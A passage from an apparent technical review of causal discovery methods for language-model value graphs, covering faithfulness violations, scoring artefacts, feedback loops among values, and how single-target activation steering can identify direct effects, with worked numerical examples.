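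This is an inference from biology to language models. Andersen does not discuss post-training, and none of the value-graph studies described so far measured cancellation. The analogy may also fail because balancing the average levels of helpfulness and caution is different from making the effects of one on the other cancel. Cancellation would require training to penalise changes in helpfulness that follow from changes in caution, but developers usually reward individual answers. Training could also keep helpfulness steady by removing the influence of caution altogether, and then the true graph would have no arrow from caution to helpfulness.

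Kang and colleagues' 17 values include neither helpfulness nor caution, though Uncertainty Avoidance is close to caution. Training probably wouldn't keep a model's Religious score steady when its Aesthetic score changes. Exact cancellation therefore seems unlikely for most pairs of values in their graphs, but more plausible for the few that developers deliberately trade off.

However, Kang and colleagues suggest that opposing effects kept some descendants from changing in their forecasting test. If such effects can hide changes in the test data, they could also have hidden dependences in the data used to build the graphs. The two cases differ somewhat, because steering can disturb several values at once without producing the same cancellation across all personas. Still, the explanation relies on frequent cancellation, which is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that assumes there is none.

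Effects can also disappear without a second path that cancels them. *When Dependence Disappears*, an article on systems that change over time, describes effects whose sign depends on the state of the system, so that they average out to almost nothing. The same could happen when researchers pool personas. If Achievement raised Anxiety Disorder by 0.3 for 55% of personas and lowered it by 0.3 for the rest, the pooled correlation would be 0.55 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.03, assuming standardised scores and equal averages in both groups. That is too small to pass Kang and colleagues' test. This explanation is more plausible than exact cancellation, because steering research suggests that effects among values vary with the type of question.

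### How cancellation reverses an arrow

The example with Security, Conformity and Tradition shows what the PC algorithm does when two paths cancel. Keep every variance at one, with these equations:

Conformity = 0.6 × Security + other influences

Tradition = 0.5 × Conformity − 0.30 × Security + other influences

Security and Conformity correlate at 0.6, and Conformity and Tradition at 0.5 − 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.32. Security and Tradition correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them in the first round, with an empty separating set. It keeps the other two edges because their partial correlations given the third value are 0.63 and 0.40. Conformity is not in the separating set, so the algorithm makes it a collider and returns Security → Conformity ← Tradition.

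This graph lacks the direct arrow from Security to Tradition and reverses the one from Conformity to Tradition. The table compares the graph's predicted effects with the true effects.

| Single-target intervention | True effect | Forecast from the returned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Security +1 | Conformity +0.6 | Conformity +0.6 |
| Conformity +1 | Tradition +0.5 | no other change |
| Tradition +1 | no other change | Conformity +0.32 |

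The forecast for Security is correct because its two effects on Tradition cancel. The other two forecasts are wrong, and more data would not correct them, because the false graph reproduces all three correlations exactly.

### Near-violations and a graph of 17 values

Near-cancellation causes the same problem in a finite sample. In the example, any direct effect between −0.339 and −0.261 keeps the correlation between Security and Tradition within 0.039 of zero, the threshold for 2,525 independent rows. If the direct effect were equally likely to be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6, it would have a 6.5% chance of falling in this range, even though exact cancellation would have probability zero.

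Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, address this problem with a stronger assumption. Given causal sufficiency and the Markov condition, plain faithfulness guarantees that the algorithm converges to the right equivalence class as the sample grows. But it doesn't give a sample size that keeps the risk of error low for every faithful graph, because some of those graphs are arbitrarily close to unfaithful. Strong faithfulness requires that whenever the graph connects two variables given some set of others, their partial correlation given that set exceeds a minimum, λ, in absolute value.

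This requirement is hard for a large graph to meet. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random graphs with effects spread evenly between −1 and 1 and counted how many had at least one connected pair with a partial correlation below λ. For graphs of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, the share was nearly 100% at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. It rose with the number of variables and the number of edges. Kang and colleagues' graphs have 17 variables, and their threshold of 0.039 lies between 0.01 and 0.1. On these assumptions, more than 90% of such graphs would contain a near-violation.

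Uhler and colleagues also proved lower bounds for particular graph shapes. The table applies their formulas to 17 values, counting only the partial correlations relevant to the PC algorithm. The last column uses the threshold for a 5% test if the data amounted to only 101 independent rows, one for each training role.

| Shape of the graph | Formula for the minimum share | λ = 0.039 | λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
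| Tree, with one route between any two values | 1 − (1 − λ)^16 | 47% | 97% |
| Single ring of edges, without a causal loop | 1 − (1 − λ)^49 | 86% | over 99% |
| One value affects 15 others, which all affect the last | 1 − (1 − λ)^245,775 | over 99% | over 99% |

Correcting for repeated personas would remove false edges but would also lead to more near-violations of faithfulness. Choosing a different threshold cannot solve both problems, so Kang and colleagues would need more personas.

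The percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because a graph counts if it has even one near-violation. With 17 values there are about 4.5 million combinations of a pair of values and a set to condition on, and a mistake about one combination may affect only one edge. Some near-violations are also harmless. In a tree nothing can cancel, so near-violations come from weak arrows, and a developer loses little by missing an effect of 0.02. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, propose the more modest goal of estimating the strength of the arrows and tolerating missing edges whose effects are small.

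Cancellation between strong effects is more serious. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects, the share of near-violations fell sharply for trees but hardly changed for dense graphs or the shape in the last row, where effects along many routes can cancel one another. If most values affect most others, a value graph will be more like these than like a tree. The exact figures depend on assuming that effects are evenly spread, and nobody knows how the effects among a model's values are distributed.

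### Dependence that comes from the scoring

Scoring can cause the opposite error, a dependence between values that have no causal connection. One cause is centring, the subtraction of each row's average. Suppose that k scores are independent and each has variance 1. Their average has variance 1/k. After centring, each score has variance 1 − 1/k, and each pair has covariance −1/k. Every pair therefore correlates at

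−(1/k) / (1 − 1/k) = −1/(k − 1)

For Schwartz's ten values, the correlation is −0.11, which a test at the 5% level would detect with a little over 300 independent rows. Conditioning on other values makes the correlation stronger. With m other values held fixed, the partial correlation is −1/(9 − m), so it is −0.2 with four fixed and −1 with all eight. With all eight fixed, the remaining two scores must add up to a known number, so one determines the other. With enough data, the algorithm keeps all 45 edges even though no value affects another.

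Centring can also hide a real relation. If only two of the ten scores are correlated, at about 0.12, centring reduces that correlation to zero. Kang and colleagues do not report centring their scores, so their graphs may not have this problem. Rozen and colleagues did centre theirs, so their scores would be a poor input for the PC algorithm.

Forced rankings have the same effect. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from +4 for the highest priority to −4 for the lowest. Each column had a fixed quota, from 8 statements at either end to 28 in the middle. The models ranked all the statements, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns to fit the quotas. Since the quotas are symmetric, the scores in every sort add up to zero. If the statements were split evenly among ten values and sorted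 at random, the average scores for any two values would again correlate at −0.11.

Zheng and colleagues used quotas to make people and models choose between competing values. They did not draw causal graphs, and the method makes sense for their purpose. But if Security and Stimulation correlated negatively in such data, part of the reason would be that a statement can only move up if another moves down. A causal analysis would have to separate this effect from any real conflict between the two values.

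In this study, the researchers ran each model ten times at each of two temperatures and used the differences between runs to map how the model arranges the statements. They could not make a map when the answers never varied, which happened with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B at both temperatures and with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview at temperature zero. Among the maps they could make, the closest match to the human map scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewording the prompt also changed the rankings a great deal. GPT-5.1's average rankings under different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature.

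A causal analyst has to drop any value whose score is constant, and Boeken and colleagues list constant variables among the causes of unfaithfulness. If Conformity affects both Security and Tradition but has the same score in every row, it creates no correlation between them. The arrows may still exist, and steering that lowered Conformity might change both of the other values. Kang and colleagues choose questions at random, which can hide this problem. Because each row uses different questions, a value's score would vary between rows even if the model never changed its answer to any question about that value. The value would stay in the table, but its variation would be pure noise.

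### Which violations leave a trace

An algorithm can detect some violations of faithfulness because they produce a pattern of independences that no faithful graph could produce. Suppose that Security has no direct effect on Tradition but lowers Stimulation by 0.6, and that Stimulation raises Tradition by 0.5. This path contributes −0.30 and cancels the path through Conformity. Security and Tradition are then independent both unconditionally and conditional on Conformity and Stimulation together. The first independence suggests that Conformity is a collider between them, but the second suggests that it isn't.

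The standard PC algorithm would miss the conflict because it stops at the first separating set it finds. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* presents conservative PC, a modified version that checks every separating set among the neighbours of the two outer variables. If the middle variable is in none of these sets, the algorithm draws a collider. If it is in all of them, the algorithm rules out a collider. If the sets disagree, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous and infers nothing from it. In the Stimulation example, conservative PC correctly draws arrows from Conformity and Stimulation to Tradition and leaves the two edges at Security undirected, whereas standard PC gets contradictory directions for the edges at Tradition.

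Conservative PC also helps with small samples. In the earlier example, standard PC drew an arrow backwards from 30 rows generated by a chain. Conservative PC would find that Security and Tradition look independent whether or not it conditions on Conformity, so it would mark the triple as ambiguous. In simulations, it drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than standard PC and almost as many true ones, and took little more time.

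Conservative PC would not help in the original cancellation example, where Security also affects Tradition directly. It still assumes adjacency-faithfulness, which means that two variables with an arrow between them remain dependent whatever the analyst conditions on. Here Security and Tradition are independent despite the arrow between them, and only the empty set separates them. Every test therefore indicates a collider, and the algorithm draws the same false arrow as before without marking it as ambiguous.

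Spirtes and Zhang separate the two cases with a condition called triangle-faithfulness, which roughly requires that no such cancellation occurs among three variables when each pair is joined by an arrow. Given this condition, the Markov condition and the assumption that the true graph has no superfluous arrows, any other violation of faithfulness is detectable in principle. They also present an even more cautious algorithm that treats missing edges as provisional until further tests confirm them. But Security, Conformity and Tradition form such a triangle, and triangles become more common as more values affect one another.

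Interactions can hide effects as well. Suppose a model scores high on Tradition when Security and Conformity are both high or both low, and low otherwise. If Security and Conformity are independent and each is high half the time, every pair of scores is unrelated, even though any two determine the third. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes an assumption under which an algorithm can detect such cases and sometimes recover part of the graph. The algorithm would need a different test from the usual one for partial correlation, because all the partial correlations in this example are zero.

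Running conservative PC on Kang and colleagues' public data would take little work. If it marked many triples as ambiguous, the arrows that depend on those triples would be unsupported. If it marked few, the result would be only modest evidence for the graphs, because correlations don't reveal cancellation within a triangle. Intervening on Conformity alone could reveal it. Tradition would rise by 0.5 for each unit increase in Conformity if the true graph were the triangle, and would stay the same if it were the collider.

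## Whether values can affect one another in loops

The PC algorithm assumes there are no causal loops, so it cannot return a graph in which Security raises Conformity and Conformity raises Security. This assumption seems to fit a language model because the network computes in a fixed order. Joshi and colleagues write each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's, starting from the input text, so no layer can change an earlier one. The model then adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text and runs again, but later tokens cannot change earlier ones.

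A value score, unlike an activation, summarises many answers, and each answer takes many runs of the network. Kang and colleagues had their models write a thought before each answer, and that thought became part of the input for the answer. A sentence about staying safe could lead to a remark about what other people expect, which could make the next sentence even more cautious. Security and Conformity would then have affected each other, even though every step of the computation ran forward.

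Schwartz's theory gives some support for loops, since compatibility and conflict between values are both mutual. That support is stronger for opposed values, which hinder each other, than for neighbouring values, whose similar motives seem more like a shared cause.

### How an acyclic computation can have a summary with a loop

Economists meet the same problem with supply and demand, a motivating example in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012). Demand in one period affects supply in the next, and supply affects later demand, so there is no loop when each period is treated separately. But the effects take days or weeks while the statistics average over much longer periods, so a graph of the averages needs arrows in both directions.

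The tokens of an answer can play the part of the weeks. Suppose that a model writes two sentences, and let S1 and C1 be the weight that the first gives to Security and Conformity, and S2 and C2 the weight that the second gives them:

S2 = ⅓ × C1 + other influences

C2 = ⅓ × S1 + other influences

This graph has two arrows, S1 → C2 and C1 → S2, and no loop. Suppose a researcher scores only the whole answer, so that Security is the average of S1 and S2, and Conformity is the average of C1 and C2. Raising S1 by 0.6 raises Security by 0.3 and Conformity by 0.1. Raising C1 by 0.6 raises Conformity by 0.3 and Security by 0.1. A graph of the two scores therefore needs an arrow in each direction, which makes a loop.

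This is a poor summary when there are only two sentences. Raising S2 by 0.6 also raises Security by 0.3, but Conformity stays the same because there is no third sentence for S2 to affect. As with total cholesterol, two changes that look the same in the score have different effects. Hyttinen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that outside influences stay constant while the variables affect one another, and that researchers measure the variables after they settle. A persona is a fairly constant influence because it stays in the prompt throughout, but a short thought followed by "yes" or "no" may not leave enough time for the values to settle.

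Which loops are possible also depends on how the questions are grouped into prompts. Kang and colleagues put one question in each prompt, so an answer about Achievement could not affect an answer about Empathy. Any loop in their data would have to be between considerations within a single answer. When one conversation contains many questions, an answer about Security can affect a later answer about Conformity, which can affect a later answer about Security.

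### The two-value loop

Suppose that value A depends on value B with weight b, and B depends on A with weight c:

A = b × B + other influences

B = c × A + other influences

Steering adds a shift d to A. This raises B by cd, which raises A by a further bcd, and so on. The total change in A is

d × (1 + bc + (bc)² + …) = d/(1 − bc)

and B changes by c times as much, or cd/(1 − bc). If both weights are ⅓ and d is 1, A rises by 1.125 and B by 0.375.

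Two values, A and B, also amplify a shift if they lower each other, because raising A lowers B, which then lowers A less. If A raises B and B lowers A, the loop dampens the shift. With weights of ⅓ and −⅓, a push that would raise A by 1 without the loop raises it by only 0.9.

The sum converges only if bc lies between −1 and 1. When bc is 1 or more, each round of the loop adds at least as much as the one before, and the values never settle. Real scores would stop at the end of their scale, so the linear equations would no longer describe them. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) covers the general problem. An acyclic model's equations always have exactly one solution, but a cyclic model's may have none or several. With several solutions, the same persona might end up very cautious or very bold depending on how its answer happened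 to begin.

An intervention can also destroy a unique solution. Suppose that Security and Conformity raise each other one for one, and that Security also raises a third value, which lowers Security by half as much. The third value limits the other two, so the system has a single equilibrium. If a researcher held the third value fixed, Security and Conformity would have no equilibrium. A value graph with loops could therefore describe a model's ordinary answers well but give no prediction for some kinds of steering.

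### Why the two scores cannot reveal the loop

If both scores have variance one and the other influences are unrelated, A and B correlate at (b + c)/(1 + bc). With both weights at ⅓, the correlation is 0.6. A single arrow with a weight of 0.6 gives the same correlation, whichever way it points. If the scores are jointly normal, we could not tell these graphs apart with any number of personas. But the graphs predict different effects from steering, as the table shows for a shift of 1 that acts directly on one value only.

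| Structure | Correlation | Shift applied to Security | Shift applied to Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security → Conformity, weight 0.6 | 0.6 | Security +1, Conformity +0.6 | Conformity +1 |
| Conformity → Security, weight 0.6 | 0.6 | Security +1 | Conformity +1, Security +0.6 |
| Loop, weight ⅓ each way | 0.6 | Security +1.125, Conformity +0.375 | Conformity +1.125, Security +0.375 |
| One internal state behind both, no arrows | 0.6 | Security +1 | Conformity +1 |

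Infinitely many loops give the same correlation as the one in the table. For any c between 0 and 0.6, setting b to (0.6 − c)/(1 − 0.6c) gives that correlation.

Adding more values does not solve the problem if hidden causes are possible. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that in a linear model one can change the weight of any arrow, or delete it, and keep all the correlations between the scores the same by adjusting the other arrows that point to the same value and the correlations among the outside influences. This result is more negative than the one for FCI because Hyttinen and colleagues do not assume faithfulness, which would rule out some of the alternatives.

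Settled scores also don't show how much of a value carries over from one sentence to the next. Suppose Security keeps 40% of its level at each step and gains 0.2 for each unit of Conformity. The settled scores are the same as in a model with no carry-over, a weight of 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = ⅓, and outside influences larger by the same proportion. A weight in a loop therefore doesn't measure the effect at any one step.

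### What PC returns when there is a loop

If the PC algorithm is given only Security and Conformity, and each affects the other, it returns an undirected edge between them. An analyst who then picks a direction leaves out one of the two effects.

With more values, PC can also add arrows. Suppose that Stimulation lowers Security, Benevolence raises Conformity, Stimulation and Benevolence are unrelated, and Security and Conformity form a loop with linear effects. PC deletes the edge between Stimulation and Benevolence. It keeps an edge between Stimulation and Conformity, although Stimulation affects Conformity only through Security. Conditioning on Security blocks that route but opens another, because Security is also a collider between Stimulation and Conformity. PC keeps an edge between Benevolence and Security for the same reason. The result has arrows from both Stimulation and Benevolence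 to both Security and Conformity, and an undirected edge between Security and Conformity.

Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, prove that PC remains correct for a broad class of nonlinear loops if its output is read more loosely. An arrow then means that one variable causes another, directly or through others, and an undirected edge leaves open whether the effect runs one way or both. The proof still assumes no hidden causes and needs a stronger version of faithfulness. Under these conditions, every two values in a loop have an undirected edge between them, and any value outside the loop with an arrow to one member has an arrow to every member. Two values that don't fit this pattern cannot be in a loop together, but two that fit may or may not be, because some graph without a loop between them always explains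 the same independences.

The stronger version of faithfulness excludes both linear systems, for which partial correlation tests work best, and discrete systems. The theorem is therefore a reason to treat undirected edges as possible loops, but it does not guarantee that Kang and colleagues' graphs are correct in this looser sense.

The graphs published by Kang and colleagues could not show a loop even if one existed, because the transitive reduction relies on a partial order of the values, which a loop rules out. This also affects the forecasting test. If Achievement and Resilience formed a loop but the graph had only an arrow from Achievement to Resilience, steering Resilience would change Achievement, and the test would count that as an unexpected change. Loops could therefore also explain the changes that Kang and colleagues attribute to imprecise steering, but they do not discuss this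 possibility.

### Algorithms that allow loops

Cyclic causal discovery (CCD) dates from 1996 and was the first algorithm of PC's type to work with loops. *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Richardson, 2013) describes its steps. CCD assumes faithfulness and no hidden causes, and begins by deleting edges as PC does. It then tests whether the two outer variables of each apparent collider become independent again when it conditions on the collider together with other variables.

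These extra tests reveal the loop in the four-value example. Suppose the loop weights are ⅓, Stimulation and Benevolence each have variance 1 and have effects of −0.5 and 0.5 respectively, and the remaining influences each have variance 0.5. The partial correlation of Stimulation and Benevolence is then as follows.

| Values held fixed | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Conformity | 0.12 |
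| Security and Conformity | 0 |

The last zero occurs because, once the Security and Conformity scores are known, the equation for Security gives information only about Stimulation and Security's other influences, and the equation for Conformity gives information only about Benevolence and Conformity's other influences. Richardson explains in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013) that no acyclic graph has this pattern of dependence, even with hidden variables.

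Two graphs remain. One is correct, and in the other, Stimulation acts on Conformity and Benevolence acts on Security. To fit the same data, the second graph would need a weight of 3 in each direction of its loop. The product of these weights is 9, so the values would never settle, and an analyst who assumes equilibrium can rule out that graph.

Questionnaire scores can sometimes reveal a loop, but only under demanding conditions. Each value in the loop needs its own outside cause, and these causes must be unrelated, which is uncommon if most values correlate. The evidence for the loop is a partial correlation of exactly zero where an acyclic graph would imply some dependence. Errors in the Security and Conformity scores would leave a small correlation there and hide the loop. Nonlinear effects would usually do the same, according to a separation rule that Forré and Mooij showed to hold for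 many cyclic models.

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles, Latent Variables & Selection Bias* (Strobl, 2018) allows for hidden causes as well as loops. *Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Causal Models* (Améndola, Dettling and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches for the graph that best fits passive data but assumes at most one direct effect between any two variables. The method could therefore find a loop of three values, but not one in which Security and Conformity affect each other directly. Researchers can learn more from steering data. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) shows how to recover linear loops from shifts whose targets are unknown, given at least three suitable experimental settings.

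### Two values read from one internal state

A shared cause inside the model, such as a general level of caution, can also look like a loop. In the last row of the table, each score correlates at about 0.77 with the shared cause. Steering that raised this cause would raise both scores, whichever value the researcher meant to steer.

To tell a loop from a shared state, a researcher would need to shift the answers about Security without shifting the shared state. In the loop with weights of ⅓, Conformity would rise by 0.375 for each unit of shift. With a shared state and no arrows, Conformity would stay the same. The researcher would also have to shift the answers about Conformity and check Security, because Conformity would also stay the same in the first test if the only arrow ran from Conformity to Security.

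Loops that run through a model's written reasoning are simpler to test. The same personas could answer the same questions twice, once after writing a thought and once with an immediate "yes" or "no". Such a loop could not operate in the immediate answers, so if Security and Conformity correlated just as strongly there, it would be an unlikely explanation for the correlation. This result would not prove that the two values share a state, because they could still affect each other back and forth between layers within one run of the network.

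A weaker correlation in the immediate answers would be harder to interpret, because leaving out the thought may also change the model's answers in other ways. The researcher could then keep the thought and edit it, adding a sentence in favour of Conformity before an answer about Security, and a sentence in favour of Security before an answer about Conformity. If both edits changed the answers, that would be evidence for a loop, provided that neither added sentence was also an argument for the other value. Such sentences may be hard to write for neighbouring values, since "people expect me to follow the rules" is a reason for Conformity and often for Security too.

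## What steering can identify if it reaches one value at a time

Researchers can use steering to answer questions that they can't answer with questionnaire scores, however many personas they add. If a researcher steers Security upwards without directly changing any other value, and Conformity also rises, then Security must affect Conformity.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) takes the optimistic view that steering methods already meet this standard, because they "target specific causal variables" and change them in controlled ways. If this is true of values, and researchers have a single-target steering method for each value dimension, they could identify much more of the causal graph than they can from questionnaires, and under some assumptions all of it.

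How much researchers could identify by steering depends on exactly what they want to know. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues recommend that any causal claim about the inside of a model specify the quantity that would answer the question (the estimand), the set of manipulations the claim covers (the intervention class), and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method had established.

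Steering one value at a time measures total effects, while the arrows in a value graph represent direct effects. The total effect of Security on Tradition is how much Tradition changes when Security rises and all the other values are free to respond. The direct effect is how much it changes when Security rises and the other values stay fixed. Researchers therefore need a further step to infer the arrows from steering results.

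### Shifting a value and setting it

Additive steering, which shifts a value by a fixed amount, is a soft intervention. Steering Conformity this way raises its average but leaves its correlation with Security unchanged, so the new data still contain information about what normally causes Conformity. After a hard intervention on Conformity, the new data contain no such information.

Definitions of soft interventions vary. Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, include any change in how a variable depends on its causes that leaves them some influence. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which only the outside influences on the variable change. Adding a fixed vector to the activations fits the narrower definition if it shifts the value by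 the same amount for every persona. Kang and colleagues multiplied SAE features by 100, which has a larger effect on personas that already activate the feature strongly, so their method is closer to the broader definition.

### Smaller equivalence classes

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, showed what hard interventions add to passive data. Setting a value removes the edges pointing into it and keeps those pointing out of it. Two graphs that fit the same passive data therefore remain equivalent only if they connect the same pairs of values after the removal. Setting Security alone reveals the direction of every edge that touches it.

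Results on what steering can identify assume that researchers leave each value alone in at least one experiment. If researchers instead always set Security and never collect passive data, they can find out whether Security affects Conformity. But if it doesn't, they cannot tell whether Conformity affects Security or the two are unrelated.

Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* that soft interventions shrink the equivalence class as much as hard ones when researchers also have passive data. Their proof adds a node to the graph for each intervention, with an arrow to the value it targets. Two graphs are equivalent if their enlarged versions connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders. For example, if Security affects Conformity, the arrow from Security and the arrow from the node for steering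 Conformity collide at Conformity. If Conformity affects Security instead, there is no such collider, and steering Conformity also changes Security.

How much steering one value can identify depends on which value is steered. Steering Conformity would distinguish the chain Security → Conformity → Tradition from its reverse and from the fork, because only Tradition would change in the chain, only Security in the reverse, and both in the fork. Steering Security would change both other values in the chain but neither in the reverse or the fork, so it couldn't tell those two apart.

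With soft interventions, researchers also need passive data, collected without steering. Suppose they steer Security in one experiment and Conformity in another, but never run the model unsteered. If these were hard interventions, the two experiments would be enough to find the direction of the arrow. Yang and colleagues show that with soft interventions, either direction can fit both data sets, because the researchers don't know what each value was like before the steering. Fortunately, running a language model without steering takes little compute.

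Both results assume that there are no loops, that no hidden variable affects more than one value, and that researchers know which value each intervention targets. Learning the equivalence class from data also requires a form of faithfulness.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, studied experiments that assign random values to variables, a type of hard intervention. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify any graph of N variables, and some graphs require that many. For Kang and colleagues' 17 values, that would be 16 experiments.

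Randomising several values at once, independently of each other, reduces the number of experiments needed to five. An experiment that randomises exactly one of two values tests whether that value affects the other. If it randomises neither, it shows only whether an edge connects them, and if it randomises both, it shows nothing about that pair. Each pair needs either a test in each direction or a test in one direction and a test for an edge. An experiment that randomises eight of the 17 values tests 8 × 9 = 72 of the 136 pairs in one direction.

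These numbers depend on there being no hidden common causes, no loops and no bias in which cases enter the data. They also depend on the researchers knowing exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, so they are a guide to how many different interventions the problem needs, but not to how many answers to collect for each.

### Hidden causes and uncertain targets

A persona can be a hidden cause, but it cannot affect the amount of steering if the researcher chooses that amount at random. Jaber and colleagues use a two-variable example to show how this helps. In the first graph, Security affects Conformity and a hidden cause affects both. In the second, Conformity affects Security and there is no hidden cause. Data collected without steering can't distinguish the graphs, but steering Security can, because it changes Conformity only in the first.

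That conclusion depends on knowing the target. If the steering might have acted directly on both values, the second graph also explains why both changed. Jaber and colleagues therefore infer the targets from the data too, comparing graphs together with lists of possible targets. The equivalence class is usually larger than with known targets, and never smaller. Given unlimited data, faithfulness and no loops, their extension of the FCI algorithm finds everything about the arrows that this kind of data can determine.

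Other methods allow for both unknown targets and loops. *SCOUT* (2026) searches for the cyclic graph and the set of targets that together make the data most probable. For linear systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues can also estimate where each shift acted and how strong it was. Researchers could use such methods to check whether each steering method has only one target, instead of relying on its name.

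### Recovering the arrows in a linear model

If the effects among values are linear, single-target steering can identify every arrow even when there are loops and hidden causes. Write the value scores as

x = Bx + Ds + e

Here x is the list of value scores. B is the matrix of direct effects, and its entry in row i and column j is the effect of value j on value i. The list s gives the amount of steering for each value, and D contains the strength of each steering method's direct effect on each value. Everything else that affects the scores, including the persona, is in e.

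Collecting the terms in x gives (I − B)x = Ds + e, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solving for the scores gives

x = (I − B)⁻¹Ds + (I − B)⁻¹e

If the researcher chooses s at random, it is unrelated to e, so the second term does not bias the comparison between steered and unsteered runs. The matrix of measured effects is therefore

T = (I − B)⁻¹D

Each column of T holds the average changes in all the scores when the researcher steers one value by one unit.

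Single-target steering means that D is diagonal, because each method acts directly on its own value and no other. Inverting both sides gives

T⁻¹ = D⁻¹(I − B)

No value has an arrow to itself, so the diagonal entries of I − B are all 1. Each diagonal entry of D is therefore one over the matching entry of T⁻¹. Once D is known, the arrows follow:

B = I − DT⁻¹

As an example, suppose that Security affects Conformity with a weight of 0.5, Conformity affects Security with a weight of 0.2, and both steering methods have a strength of 1. The researcher would measure these effects:

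| | Steer Security by 1 | Steer Conformity by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Security | 1.111 | 0.222 |
| Change in Conformity | 0.556 | 1.111 |

The steered value changes by more than 1 because the loop amplifies the shift. The inverse of this matrix has the rows (1, −0.2) and (−0.5, 1). Both diagonal entries are 1, so both steering strengths are 1/1 = 1. Subtracting the inverse from the identity matrix gives the rows (0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0), whose nonzero entries are the weights of the two original arrows.

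The method also works when researchers don't know the steering strengths. If steering Security has a strength of 2 and steering Conformity has a strength of 0.5, T has the rows (2.222, 0.111) and (1.111, 0.556). The side effect on Conformity is ten times as large as the side effect on Security, although the arrow behind it is only 2.5 times as strong. The inverse of T has the rows (0.5, −0.1) and (−1, 2). Its diagonal gives steering strengths of 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5, and the formula returns the same arrows of 0.5 and 0.2.

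This derivation doesn't require faithfulness. In the earlier example where two effects of Security on Tradition cancel, steering Security leaves Tradition unchanged. But the measured effects imply that the route through Conformity raises Tradition by 0.30, so the formula gives a direct effect of −0.30.

*Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) proves a similar result for hard interventions. All arrows are identifiable if, for every ordered pair of values, some experiment sets the first value and measures the second without setting it. The result also allows loops and hidden causes and does not need faithfulness, although the effects around a loop must not add up to exactly 1. By the paper's count, six well-chosen experiments would be enough for 17 values if each could set several values at once.

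Soft interventions could in principle estimate all of T in a single experiment. Because a steered value is still affected by its causes, a researcher could steer each of the 17 values by an independent random amount in every run, then use regression to estimate each column of T. Steering one value at a time is simpler and less likely to push the model into strange behaviour. Running 101 personas under 17 steered conditions and one unsteered condition would take 18 × 101 = 1,818 rows, fewer than the 2,525 that Kang and colleagues collected for each model.

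### The same method with genes

Biologists already have data of this kind, because they can suppress one gene and measure the activity of many others. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data*, used essentially the same formula to estimate a network of 788 genes. They found 131,155 significant effects of one gene on another, but their network had only 10,423 arrows, or 1.7% of the possible ones, because one arrow can contribute to many total effects. Drawing an arrow for every significant effect would have produced more than twelve times as many.

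They also found 4,183 pairs of genes for which the effect along the shortest path through the network was larger than the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled part of it. We can't infer from this how common cancellation is among a model's values, but it is a good reason to prefer methods that still work when it occurs.

The formula is very sensitive to noise, so Brown and colleagues used an approximate inverse of their matrix of measured effects, chosen to have few non-zero entries. This assumes that most genes do not directly affect most others. In simulations with 50 variables, the method did much better than the others when there were loops and hidden causes. It did comparatively poorly when the effects in the network were small and the interventions weak. A value graph has only 17 variables, but it may be much denser than a gene network, in which case assuming few arrows would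 help less.

### What the linear method still assumes

Researchers can invert T only if they have a working steering method for every value. If they could not steer one of the 17 values, they could still recover the arrows into it. They generally could not recover the arrows out of it or among the other 16, because some of the measured effects might pass through that value.

Weak steering also makes the estimated strengths of the arrows imprecise. With two values, the estimated strength of the arrow from Security to Conformity is the change in Conformity divided by the change in Security when Security is steered. An error of 0.02 in the change in Conformity puts the estimate off by 0.02 if steering raises Security by 1, and by 0.2 if it raises Security by only 0.1.

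Kang and colleagues' scores would give fairly rough estimates. Suppose each score averages six answers, answers in favour and against are equally common, and answers in the steered and unsteered runs are unrelated. With 101 personas, the standard error of an average change is about 0.06. If steering raises Security by 0.5, the estimate of an arrow from Security has a standard error of at least 0.11, so the estimate might not be statistically significant even if the true effect is 0.2. Asking the same questions in both runs would help, because much of the variation between questions would cancel.

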